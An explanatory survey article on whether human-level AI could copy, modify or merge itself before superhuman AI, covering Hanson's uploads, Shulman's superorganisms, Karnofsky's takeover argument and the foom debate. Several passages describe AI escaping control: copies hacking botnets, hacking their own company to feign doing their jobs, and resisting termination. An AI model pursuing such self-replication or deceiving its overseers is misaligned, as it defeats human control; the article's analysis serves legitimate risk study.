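# Whether human-level AI could copy, modify and merge itself before superhuman AI arrives

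## What copying, self-modification and merging mean for an AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are software, which people routinely copy, modify and merge. An AI system about as able as a skilled person might therefore be able to copy itself, change its own workings or merge with another AI system, none of which anyone can do with a human mind. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether this could happen while AI was still near human level, or whether AI far beyond human ability would arrive first. The order matters partly for safety. In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an introduction for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes that a slow rise in ability could give people a chance to intervene before AI becomes dangerously capable.

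### What a trained model is

Today's leading AI systems are built with deep learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The program is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the network processes an example, and an algorithm measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After a vast number of repetitions, the weights hold what the network has learned. The weights of a finished model are stored in ordinary computer files.

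Producing a model's weights is expensive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that pre-training, the main stage of training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model through post-training, or fine-tuning, which needs less computing power. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use.

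To run an AI model, someone needs its weight files and a program that loads them. *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, provides 2.8 trillion weights and a few lines of code that load them and start a server to answer requests. The files take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight, or about 1.4 terabytes if each weight is rounded to half a byte, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report by 问舟 (2026) for a Chinese technology news site.

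Most people use AI models through an AI system, which Bengio and colleagues distinguish from the model inside it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat window, web access and other components to a model such as GPT-5. A system has instructions, which are text describing its task. It may also have a memory, usually stored notes that the program feeds back to the model later, and tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The code that connects these parts is called scaffolding. A system that uses all this to pursue a goal with little human oversight is an AI agent.

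### Copying

A copy is a separate running instance of the same weights, whether people or an AI started it. Duplicate weight files on a disk do not count as a copy until a machine loads and runs them, which costs far more than duplicating the files.

An AI model's files can be copied quickly. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the programmer Simon Willison noted that its weights came to 1.56 terabytes, which a connection of ten gigabits a second can transfer in about 21 minutes. Willison (2026) also found that OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, was already offering K3 from seven providers. Each provider had everything the model had learned without repeating any of the training, whereas a human expert has to spend years teaching a second one.

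Running the files costs more than copying them. 问舟 points out that being able to download K3.1 Pro is very different from being able to run it, since a single machine with consumer graphics cards is basically not powerful enough. A new copy therefore needs serious hardware, and someone has to pay for it. The company that trained the model already has such hardware. Hastings-Woodhouse gives a rule of thumb that training a model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it. If this is read loosely as a ratio of machines, the cluster that trained a model could run 100 to 1,000 copies of it. Such a surplus is called a hardware overhang, meaning that more computing power already exists than the first human-level AI needs, so many copies can run at once.

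It is less obvious what makes the second instance a copy of "itself". *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a philosophical paper on how people recognise an AI's character, lists six ways of framing an AI self: the weights, one running instance, the collective of instances, the lineage of successive models, the character, or the whole system with its scaffolding. Two instances of the same weights are the same self under the first framing but may not be under others. If one has spent a week on a project and the other starts with an empty memory, they share their training, but the second remembers nothing of that week. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) treats this lack of psychological connection between instances as the main objection to counting them as one mind.

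Identical weights are enough to count two systems as copies, but what an AI considers its self may matter more for predicting whether it would copy itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which variants of a model with different self-conceptions tended to preserve whichever attribute they identified with, and to resist ending it. The paper also describes a scenario in which someone proposes a complete copy that would not improve performance on any task, which separates a preference for replication itself from a preference for getting work done. An AI that identified with its goal, for example, might have no particular reason to copy its weights if another system would pursue the goal equally well.

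### Self-modification

Self-modification means an AI system changing its own instructions, memory, surrounding program (scaffolding), weights or design. These differ so much in difficulty that the claim "AI can modify itself" is nearly meaningless unless we know which one is meant. Instructions and memory are text, which any agent with permission to edit the right file can change. Scaffolding is ordinary code, and changing it can make a system more useful without changing the model itself.

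Weights are also just numbers in a file, so there is no barrier in principle to overwriting them. The difficulty is knowing what to write. As Bengio and colleagues explain, the network's features (the patterns it uses to interpret its input) are things that training discovered, and no programmer coded them by hand. Nobody can open the file, find the passage on chemistry and improve it. What developers do instead is train further. In its simplest form, each step of training changes every weight *w* by the rule

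*w*(new) = *w* − *η* × (∂*L*/∂*w*)

where *L* is a measure of error on some set of examples, ∂*L*/∂*w* is how much that error rises when *w* rises a little, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The rule moves all the weights at once in the direction that reduces error on the examples. It gives no assurance about anything else the model does, and Bengio and colleagues report that even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why models acquire new capabilities. An AI that set out to change its own weights would, at least at first, have the same blunt instrument. It would have to choose examples, run the training, and test the result to see what it had got.

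K3.1 Pro is an example of a deliberate change of this kind. Moonshot made it by training K3 further with large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, across several hundred fields. According to 问舟, the company also replaced some of the layers that relate each part of a text to every other part with a type that needs less computation, so the design changed as well as the weights. Moonshot could still build on K3, but a more radical change of design would normally require a new pre-training run, with the chips and months that involves.

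### Merging

Writers use "merging" for at least three different things.

- *Joining weights.* Someone combines the numbers of two models into a single new set, which works only under certain conditions, since the two files have to correspond to each other in some way.
- *Joining what the systems have learned.* One system passes its knowledge to another. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher". Bengio and colleagues mention cases in which as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model were enough to fine-tune a highly capable student. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, has gone further and imagined thousands of copies as "hive minds", in which whatever one copy learns, all of them learn.
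- *Joining goals.* Two systems with different aims commit themselves to a common one, or build a successor that pursues a compromise between them. This is closer to a treaty or a company merger than to an operation on files, and the weights of both systems may stay as they were.

Two models can share everything they know and still work for rival owners. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation cannot by itself advance the best models, because it needs an existing model as a teacher, although it does spread their abilities quickly and cheaply. This may limit how much merging could achieve, but joining two systems that know different things could still produce one that knows more than either.

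### Operations by developers and operations by the AI

People can already copy, modify and merge AI systems. Companies that serve popular models start thousands of copies a day, Moonshot turned K3 into K3.1 Pro, and distillation is standard practice. These examples show that the operations are technically possible, but not that an AI system could carry them out itself. People who argue about self-copying AI sometimes treat evidence for the first claim as evidence for the second.

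A model that runs on a company's servers takes in text and produces text, which does not in itself give it access to the files that hold its weights. To copy itself, it would have to obtain those files, find another machine with enough memory, pay for or break into that machine, transfer more than a terabyte of data, and get the program running there. If its owners objected, it would have to do all this without their noticing, or in a way they could not reverse. Self-replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. Bengio and colleagues use a broader term, "autonomous replication and adaptation", for the ability to create or maintain copies or variants in various circumstances, and they list it among the capabilities relevant to a loss of human control. Researchers have tested such abilities in controlled settings.

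Anyone can easily download a model with public weights, such as K3.1 Pro, and no one can recall the downloaded files. The remaining obstacles to running a copy are hardware and money.

A system that acts "without human help" is also not necessarily acting "on its own initiative". A person could instruct an agent to replicate and then leave it alone, in which case the agent would need the ability to replicate but not the inclination. A system might also tend to preserve itself but lack the skill to do so. Bengio and colleagues draw a similar distinction for loss of control, which they say requires sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the other two.

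### The stages from human level to superhuman AI

The idea that AI might move quickly beyond human level dates back at least to the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good expected that the first one would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and that ultraintelligent machines would design all later ones. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". This process, in which each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next, is now called recursive self-improvement.

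The philosopher David Chalmers later gave the argument a more careful form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divides the path into three stages:

- **AI** is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **AI++**, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers then argues that AI will lead to AI+ soon afterwards, and AI+ to AI++ soon after that, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it. He defines "soon" as within decades to be conservative, but finds years not unreasonable and mentions that some people would say days or less for the step from AI+ to AI++.

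The first step depends on how people reach human level. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Machine learning is likely to be extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. An emulation, or upload, is a hypothetical software copy of a particular human brain. Emulation may not be extendible, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. But emulations would be as easy to duplicate as any other software, and Chalmers suggests that emulated brains on faster hardware or in large clusters might reach AI+ much sooner than people could without them.

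That example shows a gap in the three stages, which rank systems by intelligence. Chalmers explicitly sets speed aside, since a mind isn't more intelligent just because it is faster. He mentions the number of minds only in a footnote, about the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff's idea of what Chalmers calls a "population explosion" of artificial researchers. Self-modification, if it works, moves a system up Chalmers's scale, while copying adds more systems at the same level.

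The terms in current use do not quite match Chalmers's either. Human-level AI can do roughly any cognitive work a skilled person can, which is a higher standard than Chalmers's average human. Superhuman AI is far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work, so a system slightly better than the best human researcher would be AI+ but not superhuman. Superhuman AI need not, however, be as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

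### Why human level is not one date

AI systems are better at some tasks than others, but all these definitions treat ability as a single quantity. Bengio and colleagues called AI capabilities "jagged" in February 2026, when leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. If human-level AI has to match skilled people at roughly everything, it will arrive only when AI reaches that level in its weakest field. By then the same system may be far ahead of people in other fields, so there may never be a system that is only human-level in every field.

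Chalmers avoids this problem by asking about particular capacities instead of "intelligence". The argument for an explosion needs a self-amplifying capacity *G*, such as programming ability, where an increase in *G* brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with *G*. It also needs a capacity *H* that people care about, such as skill at science, and a correlation between the two so that *H* rises with *G*. The same approach helps with copying, modifying and merging, because each requires different skills. Self-replication requires skill with servers, networks and perhaps security. Making useful changes to weights requires skill at AI research. Merging goals might require negotiation and a way for each side to check that the other was keeping its word. There is no reason to expect all of these to mature in the same year.

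### Four dates and three views

The question can therefore take the form of an ordering of four dates. Let *C* be the date on which a human-level AI can first copy itself without human help, *M* the date on which one can first modify itself, *J* the date on which one can first join with another system, and *S* the date of the first superhuman AI. The interval is the time, if any, between the earliest of the first three dates and the last:

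interval = *S* − min(*C*, *M*, *J*)

If *S* comes first, there is no interval. If weaker systems can already perform one of the operations, the interval starts as soon as AI reaches human level. The result depends on definitions, especially for *M*, since a system that can rewrite its own notes might arrive years before one that can usefully retrain its own weights. *J* also has three possible dates, one for each meaning of merging.

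On one view, human-level AI would be able to copy, modify and merge itself well before superhuman AI existed, and what it did with those abilities would shape everything that came after. On a second view, AI would pass through the human range so fast that there would be almost no interval between *S* and the other dates. On a third, human-level AI would gain little from these abilities even if it had them, which could be true however long the interval was.

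## The view that human-level AI would copy, modify and merge itself first

Copying a program is quick and doesn't require understanding how it works, but making it more intelligent is slower, or at least less certain. People who expect a long and eventful interval between human-level and superhuman AI tend to start from this difference. If the first human-level AI is a set of files, a great many copies of it could be at work while researchers were still looking for a way to build something far above human level. The effects of having many copies would then come before the effects of superhuman intelligence.

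### An economy of copied people

Robin Hanson, now an economist, worked out an early version of this argument for emulations in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He supposes that designing an intelligent program from scratch proves extremely hard, but that researchers learn how small parts of the brain, such as synapses and cells, respond to their neighbours. They could then scan a whole brain and run a model of it on a computer without knowing how the larger parts work together. Hanson compares this to moving software to a new kind of machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the software. The resulting upload would be about as intelligent as the person scanned.

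The economic consequences come from copying. Hanson imagines someone offering to pay for a copy of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She might agree if the copy could earn enough to have a life worth living. If lawyers' wages are high, the copy could borrow the money for its own computer and still be glad to exist. It would need no upbringing or law school. An upload who accepts this reasoning would keep making copies until wages fell to the lowest she would work for, and a few such uploads would be enough to lower wages across the profession. A large fraction of contract lawyers could end up being copies of one person.

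Hanson expects the number of uploads to grow about as fast as factories can build computers for them and borrowers can raise the money. Wages would fall while total wealth rose, so ordinary people who owned enough shares or land could grow richer without working. Because a copy starts with exactly its original's outlook, the uploads most willing to copy themselves and work for little would soon outnumber the rest, changing the values of the population. These changes would not require uploads more intelligent than humans.

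Of the four dates, Hanson puts *C*, the date of copying, before *M* and *J*. He thinks the upload era would end when people either built human-level AI at a competitive cost or learned enough about brains to modify them substantially, "perhaps merging distinct copies". The era might be short in calendar time but long for those living in it. One of Hanson's examples is an upload with a body 7 millimetres tall and a mind about 260 times as fast as ours, which would experience one calendar year as about 260 years.

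Capable AI has come from machine learning, and nobody has emulated a human brain. But developers can copy trained models without fully understanding them, which is the property the argument depends on. The lawyer's choice does not carry over, because the owner of an AI model decides how many copies to run. The owner has a reason to add another copy as long as it earns more than its hardware costs, which could push wages even lower than Hanson's uploads would accept. Because people would still be doing the copying, this supports the claim that the number of copies would matter before superhuman AI better than the claim that AI would multiply itself.

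### Copies that accept deletion

The copies Hanson describes mostly compete with one another. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, considered what copies could do if they cooperated completely. His paper *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations, each willing to sacrifice itself for the group's aims. In practice, the main sacrifice is accepting deletion, which frees a computer for another copy.

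This willingness could raise output. People work much better at some moments than at others, so a superorganism could save the state of a worker at its most productive, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold on any task that takes less than about an hour. For a longer job, a copy could study the problem first, and the superorganism could then save a new state that included what the copy had learned.

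Shulman expects even more from experiments. A superorganism could try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies of the same emulation, then use the best performers as the template for the next generation. It could also alter the emulation software to mimic drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. This self-modification by trial and error would need little theory of how a mind works. If Shulman is right, *M* could follow *C* quite closely, because a mind that can easily copy itself has plenty of test subjects.

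Copying might also let superorganisms merge their goals, at least in part, without merging their minds. A superorganism could test one saved state exhaustively to learn its loyalties, then run many copies of it, deleting each one before experience changed its values. Rival superorganisms could use such copies to enforce a treaty. Each side would contribute members to joint inspection teams, and regular resets to a saved state would stop the inspectors from carrying secrets home. Shulman suggests that many superorganisms could combine in this way into a "singleton", a single decision-making authority for the whole world.

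The argument that superorganisms would spread is economic. Where competition has driven wages down to the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage lets one lineage outbid the others for computers. Shulman also considers a country that could destroy its rival but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary individuals would regard that as a disaster, but a superorganism could replace its losses as soon as it had new hardware, so it would lose little more from the war than from an ordinary round of deletions.

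Shulman addresses whether anyone would agree to deletion by citing a survey of philosophers. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a "teletransporter", which destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person would die. But Shulman acknowledges that the question, which is about one's own continuation, does not cover copies that branched off earlier.

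Companies already carry out part of the scheme routinely when they start each session of an AI model from the same stored weights and end it when the work is done. They don't have to persuade the model, but an AI acting for itself would need a reason to go along. The experiments on self-conception suggest that its willingness would depend on what it took itself to be. It might fit very well into a superorganism if it identified with its weights or its goal, but would fit poorly if it identified with a single running instance.

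### Two conditions for a digital advantage

Kaj Sotala, then a research associate at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected these arguments and others in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012). The paper sorts the advantages of a mind that runs on a computer into four groups. Hardware advantages include speed, and a mind that thought only 10% faster than a person would gain more than a month each year. Self-improvement advantages include better algorithms and new "mental modules", such as a sense for program code comparable to our sense of sight. Cooperative advantages include copying, shared goals and the direct transfer of skills. The last group is human handicaps that a digital mind might lack, such as biased reasoning.

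Sotala gives the example of a standard production-planning problem on which performance improved about 43 million times between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. People made those improvements, and a planning problem is much narrower than a mind, but the example shows that better algorithms can greatly improve performance without faster hardware.

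According to Sotala, how much a digital mind could gain from these advantages depends on how fast hardware grows and how easily someone can understand and modify a mind. The advantages rely on these two conditions to different degrees.

| Advantage | Depends on plentiful hardware | Depends on modifiable minds |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking faster | Yes | No |
| Copying | Yes | No |
| Considering more things at once | Yes | Yes |
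| Designing new mental modules | Partly | Yes |
| Overcoming biases | Partly | Yes |
| Communicating better | Partly | Yes |
| Cooperating perfectly | Little | Yes |
| Sharing skills | Little | Yes |

If minds turn out to be hard to modify, speed and copying are the only advantages left. Minds could be hard to modify if general intelligence is a "swiss army knife" of special tricks instead of something that follows from a compact theory. Trained neural networks look more like a collection of tricks, since nobody can tell what they have learned by reading their weights. On Sotala's analysis, this difficulty would make self-improvement slow and leave copying as the main thing human-level AI could do for itself, perhaps for a long time. If minds were easy to modify, the other advantages would arrive at about the same time as copying, and the interval before superhuman AI might be short.

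Plentiful hardware could be the overhang described earlier. Sotala thought an overhang could arise if software developed more slowly than hardware. Deep learning can produce one even if both advance at the same pace, because the machines that train a model can then run copies of it.

Sotala does not think a long interval would necessarily be safe. Digital minds might stay fairly weak for years until a breakthrough in hardware or software suddenly made them much stronger, or several groups of them might keep one another in check until something upset the balance.

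### Firms made of copies

Emulations are copies of people, with interests of their own. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (January 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies similar reasoning to the descendants of today's language models. He argues that even people who expect human-level AI soon think too much about how clever each model will be and overlook the collective advantages that models would have because they are digital. He imagines a company in which AI systems do every job, including management.

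A company today has to find and train its talent, but an automated one could run a million copies of an engineer as good as its best. It could also afford to train that engineer for much longer, because it would spread the cost over all the copies. It could copy a whole team that had worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Patel expects the biggest change in management. Copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and answer every customer. They would share one view of the company's purpose, so employees would no longer pursue their own aims at the company's expense.

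Merging would let this company learn as a unit. A central AI would distil smaller, specialised copies of itself, send them out, and take back everything they had learned. Patel suggests it might do this through written summaries, through shared internal representations, or by editing its own weights to add a particular insight. Patel also expects automated firms to evolve. Human firms rarely reproduce, because much of what makes them successful is in people who cannot be duplicated. A firm made of software could copy itself, including its culture, and competition could then select among the copies.

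Patel gives only a 25% chance that this roughly describes how such firms will operate. Copying and distillation already work, but merging depends on techniques that Patel mostly imagines. The essay's nearest real example is Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers. Tesla is training one model on pooled data, which is much less than merging thousands of minds without losing anything.

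Patel sees limits even if the techniques work. A company that plans everything internally can lose touch with reality, so it would still need profits and losses to judge its plans. Its shareholders would know almost nothing compared with the AI running it. In a footnote, Patel also doubts that perfect communication is desirable, because having to put a thought into a limited set of symbols may be what turns a mass of information into an insight.

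### The arithmetic of copies

All these arguments need an actual number of copies, which depends on whose computers the AI can use. An AI with no hardware of its own might try to steal some. Sotala estimates that a digital mind that could hack as many computers as the best criminals of the day could make about 12,000 copies of itself. He gives the inputs but not the working, which can be rebuilt as follows:

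1. Folding@Home, a project that borrows idle home computers for scientific calculations, got about 10¹⁵ operations per second from 290,000 machines, or about 3.4 billion each.
2. The largest estimate for a botnet, a network of hacked computers, was 350,000 machines. At the same rate, they would supply about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.
3. Sotala assumes that future personal computers will be 100 times as powerful, which raises the total to 1.2 × 10¹⁷.
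4. He assumes that one mind needs 10¹³ operations per second, and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 10¹³ = 12,000.

Sotala calls the estimate relatively conservative, but it is very sensitive to its inputs. Another study he cites found that botnets rarely have more than a few thousand effective members, and 3,000 machines would support only about 100 copies. The amount of computing power a mind requires is even less certain. At 10¹¹ operations per second, the lowest specific figure Sotala quotes, the same botnet could run 1.2 million copies. It could not run even one emulation that required 10¹⁸, the bottom of the range he quotes for uploads.

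On these assumptions, each copy needs the power of about 29 home computers, which would have to work as a single machine over ordinary internet connections. They might also be unable to exchange data fast enough, even if their combined processing power were sufficient.

The company that trained the AI is in a much better position, because it can turn its training machines over to running copies. If training took *T* operations and one mind needs *r* operations per second, the same amount of computing would keep one mind running for *T*/*r* seconds. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, takes *T* as 10³⁰ and *r* as 10¹⁴, figures based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Then

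*T*/*r* = 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

and since a year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, this comes to a little over 300 million mind-years, meaning years of work by one mind.

Mind-years measure total work, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the same machines could run about 300 million copies at once. If it took three months, the machines must be four times as powerful and could run about 1.3 billion. Running each copy at ten times human speed would take ten times the computing power, so the machines could run a tenth as many. The number of mind-years is also inversely proportional to *r*. If a mind needed 10¹⁵ operations per second instead of 10¹⁴, there would be 30 million mind-years instead of 300 million.

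Similar estimates for real models are smaller but still large. *Counting AGIs* (2024) quotes an estimate that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 in parallel, each producing ten words a second.

### Whether numbers alone could be decisive

Karnofsky uses these figures to argue that human-level AI could overpower humanity without becoming superhuman. He assumes only that each AI can do what a skilled person working remotely on a computer can do, whereas earlier writers had mostly pictured a superintelligence that invents new weapons or manipulates people with more than human skill. He sets aside whether AI would want to attack anyone and considers what would happen if it did.

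Several hundred million copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. These initial copies could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the computers they had, and their numbers might soon reach billions. Karnofsky compares the situation to a population of highly skilled humans on another planet, as large as ours and growing fast, trying to bring down civilisation through the internet.

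Karnofsky accepts that switching off the servers would make things harder for the AI, but describes several ways around it. The copies could use payment, threats or promises to get people to rent property and machines for them. They could hack the company that ran them and make it look as though they were doing their jobs. Once they had enough computers and equipment somewhere safe, they could build up their strength without most people realising how serious the threat was.

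Limiting the number of copies might not solve the problem either. If people ran human-level AI on only a small part of the world's computers, the rest would be what Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One AI that broke into a few servers could make some copies, which could earn money to pay for more. This version of the argument depends on the AI copying itself, whereas in the main version the company makes the first few hundred million copies because they are profitable.

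Much of the conclusion depends on Karnofsky's assumption that the copies share a goal opposed to ours and will act on it together, including copies run by different companies. Without that coordination, hundreds of millions of AI workers might be more like a large new workforce than an army. A group that did act together might exceed human level, even if each member was only human-level.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a similar scenario with more capable minds, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). The computers that trained the model could run millions of instances of it, each taking in information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. These instances could work on separate tasks or together, perhaps with groups fine-tuned for particular kinds of work. Amodei asks how a national security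 adviser should react to 50 million such minds that can take ten actions for every one of ours. By the arithmetic above, running them would take as much computing power as running 500 million copies of the same model at human speed.

The AIs in Amodei's essay are better than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which puts them above human level, at AI+ on Chalmers's scale. The essay therefore supports a period of human-level AI less strongly than Karnofsky's does, but it does support the idea that a very capable AI would arrive as a population from the start.

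### How many AI workers today's chips could run

Karnofsky's inputs describe a hypothetical model, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, started from real chips and the models that run on them. In October 2025, its *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that the company could deploy about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

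The calculation is in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for running models, enough for about 10²⁵ operations a day. (At that rate, the training in Karnofsky's example would take about 270 years.) From this and data on ChatGPT use, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute produces the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's chips would produce as many tokens a day as about 80 million people.

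That estimate assumes that models and people get the same amount of work done per token. On software tasks that take people an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, which implies only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. The figure of 7 million is a compromise between the two methods. Some earlier estimates assumed that each worker needs as much computing power as a human brain. If that is 10¹⁵ operations per second, the same chips could run only about 100,000 workers. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as one worker, which more data about chips will not settle.

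Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that the world's chips at the end of 2025 could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on how much text each request involved. If such a model needed as many tokens per hour of human work as GPT-5 did on those software tasks, this would be enough for between 2 million and 700 million workers at once. The figure is probably higher now. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6 times.

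The most recent estimate, from October 2026, includes chips that do not exist yet. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) start from projected shipments from 2025 through 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, whose supply limits the production of AI chips. They calculate how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalents, this memory could supply, and multiply by the number of agents each chip could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 million to 171 million agents running the best models at the same time. Because agents need no nights or weekends off, Li and Bye equate their hours to those of about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with an estimated 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

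These totals assume that data centres are ready for all the chips and that every chip runs agents. In a separate revenue calculation, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the computing power serves paying customers. If only that share went to agents, the range for the best models would fall to between 7 million and 34 million. Sceptics argue that scarce hardware would limit the number of copies further.

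The estimate also counts hours without measuring the quality of the work, and each agent is a session of a current model. A human-level AI might need more computing power than such a session, in which case the same chips would run fewer copies. This is especially likely if the AI reached human level only by reasoning at great length about each problem.

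## The view that AI would pass through human level too fast for an interval

An AI that could improve its own design might use the spare machines in a hardware overhang to make itself superhuman rather than to run copies of itself. If that took days or weeks, the period in which AI could copy and modify itself at human level would be very short.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case for this view and debated it with Hanson in blog posts in late 2008. The institute later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for a sudden, steep rise in an AI's ability.

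### A small stretch of the scale

People usually picture intelligence as a scale from the "village idiot" to Einstein. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky redraws the scale to include other minds. A mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, and the line continues to the right. He places the two humans very close together because their brains have the same parts, so Einstein's can differ only by minor adjustments to a common design. He says a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far to the right.

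If AI moved along this scale at a steady pace, it would pass from the least to the most able human very quickly. But the scale compares designs, and researchers can take decades to find a small change in design. The diagram makes a short interval plausible, but Yudkowsky needs a further reason to expect speed, and the reason he gives is self-modification.

### Improvement that feeds on itself

So far, people have improved AI using brains that stay much the same. In *Hard takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky compares a constant investment of this kind to holding a bond without reinvesting the returns. An AI that rewrote its own algorithms would be reinvesting them. If *m* is the rate of return and *t* is time, the two cases are

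*y* = *mt* (without reinvestment)

d*y*/d*t* = *my*, so *y* = *e*^(*mt*) (with reinvestment)

A bond worth 1 that pays 10% a year earns 5 in interest over fifty years in the first case. In the second, the holding grows to about 148.

Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI either to stall, because its improvements don't lead to further ones, or to improve too fast for people to follow. Its progress would be slow enough to follow only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate, which he compares to flying through a keyhole.

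One reader replied that the equation has no keyhole, because the rate *m* can take any value. The doubling time is about 0.69/*m*, so it could be a day or thirty years. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky thought nobody could calculate the course of a takeoff, which makes it hard to insist that one might last a day but not six months. Yudkowsky answered that you can judge a target to be small without predicting a path, just as you can judge that an asteroid must pass through a small region of space to hit the Earth. But astronomers know roughly what paths an asteroid could take, and nobody knows that much about *m*.

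Extra hardware could also make slow self-improvement fast. Yudkowsky imagines an AI on a thousand processors that needs fifty years to carry out the improvements it has already planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. If this gave it 10,000 times as much computing power but made it improve only ten times as fast, it would still need only five years. Every later improvement would also run on the larger system and so lead to more improvements than before. He compares this to piling up uranium until a chain reaction sustains itself.

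This AI spreads to other machines, but it uses them to enlarge one mind instead of running many separate ones. Yudkowsky doubts that many smaller minds can match one larger mind. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees together don't match a human. He thinks a thousand scientists who talk to one another also don't match one mind that has read all their papers and can connect the contents directly. If he is right, running many human-level copies would be a poor use of the hardware.

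Yudkowsky expects the largest jump when an AI understands AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on it. He guesses this would happen at about human level. Useful self-modification (*M*) would then arrive at about the same point, and superhuman AI (*S*) would follow almost at once. Copying (*C*) might come earlier, since taking over badly defended computers may not require genius, but it would have little time to matter.

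### Thousands of small insights

In Hanson's scenario, uploads would multiply at human level, and he expected AI to develop gradually too. Scott Alexander's later account of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, compares the change Hanson expected to the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which each new technology helped people invent others.

Hanson asked his readers to imagine a company called UberTool that plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make better versions, and continue in private until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing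 and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals. But the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving its tools, by the time it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

Hanson doubts that a few more big ideas would have helped Engelbart. Most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users. If intelligence is similar, a single AI working on its own code would soon run out of improvements it could find alone.

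Yudkowsky replied that the important factor is how quickly a process's output becomes its input. Better tools did not change the brains of Engelbart's engineers, whereas a self-modifying AI would improve the system that makes the improvements. Hanson did not see why AIs should have a greater cumulative advantage than human toolmakers.

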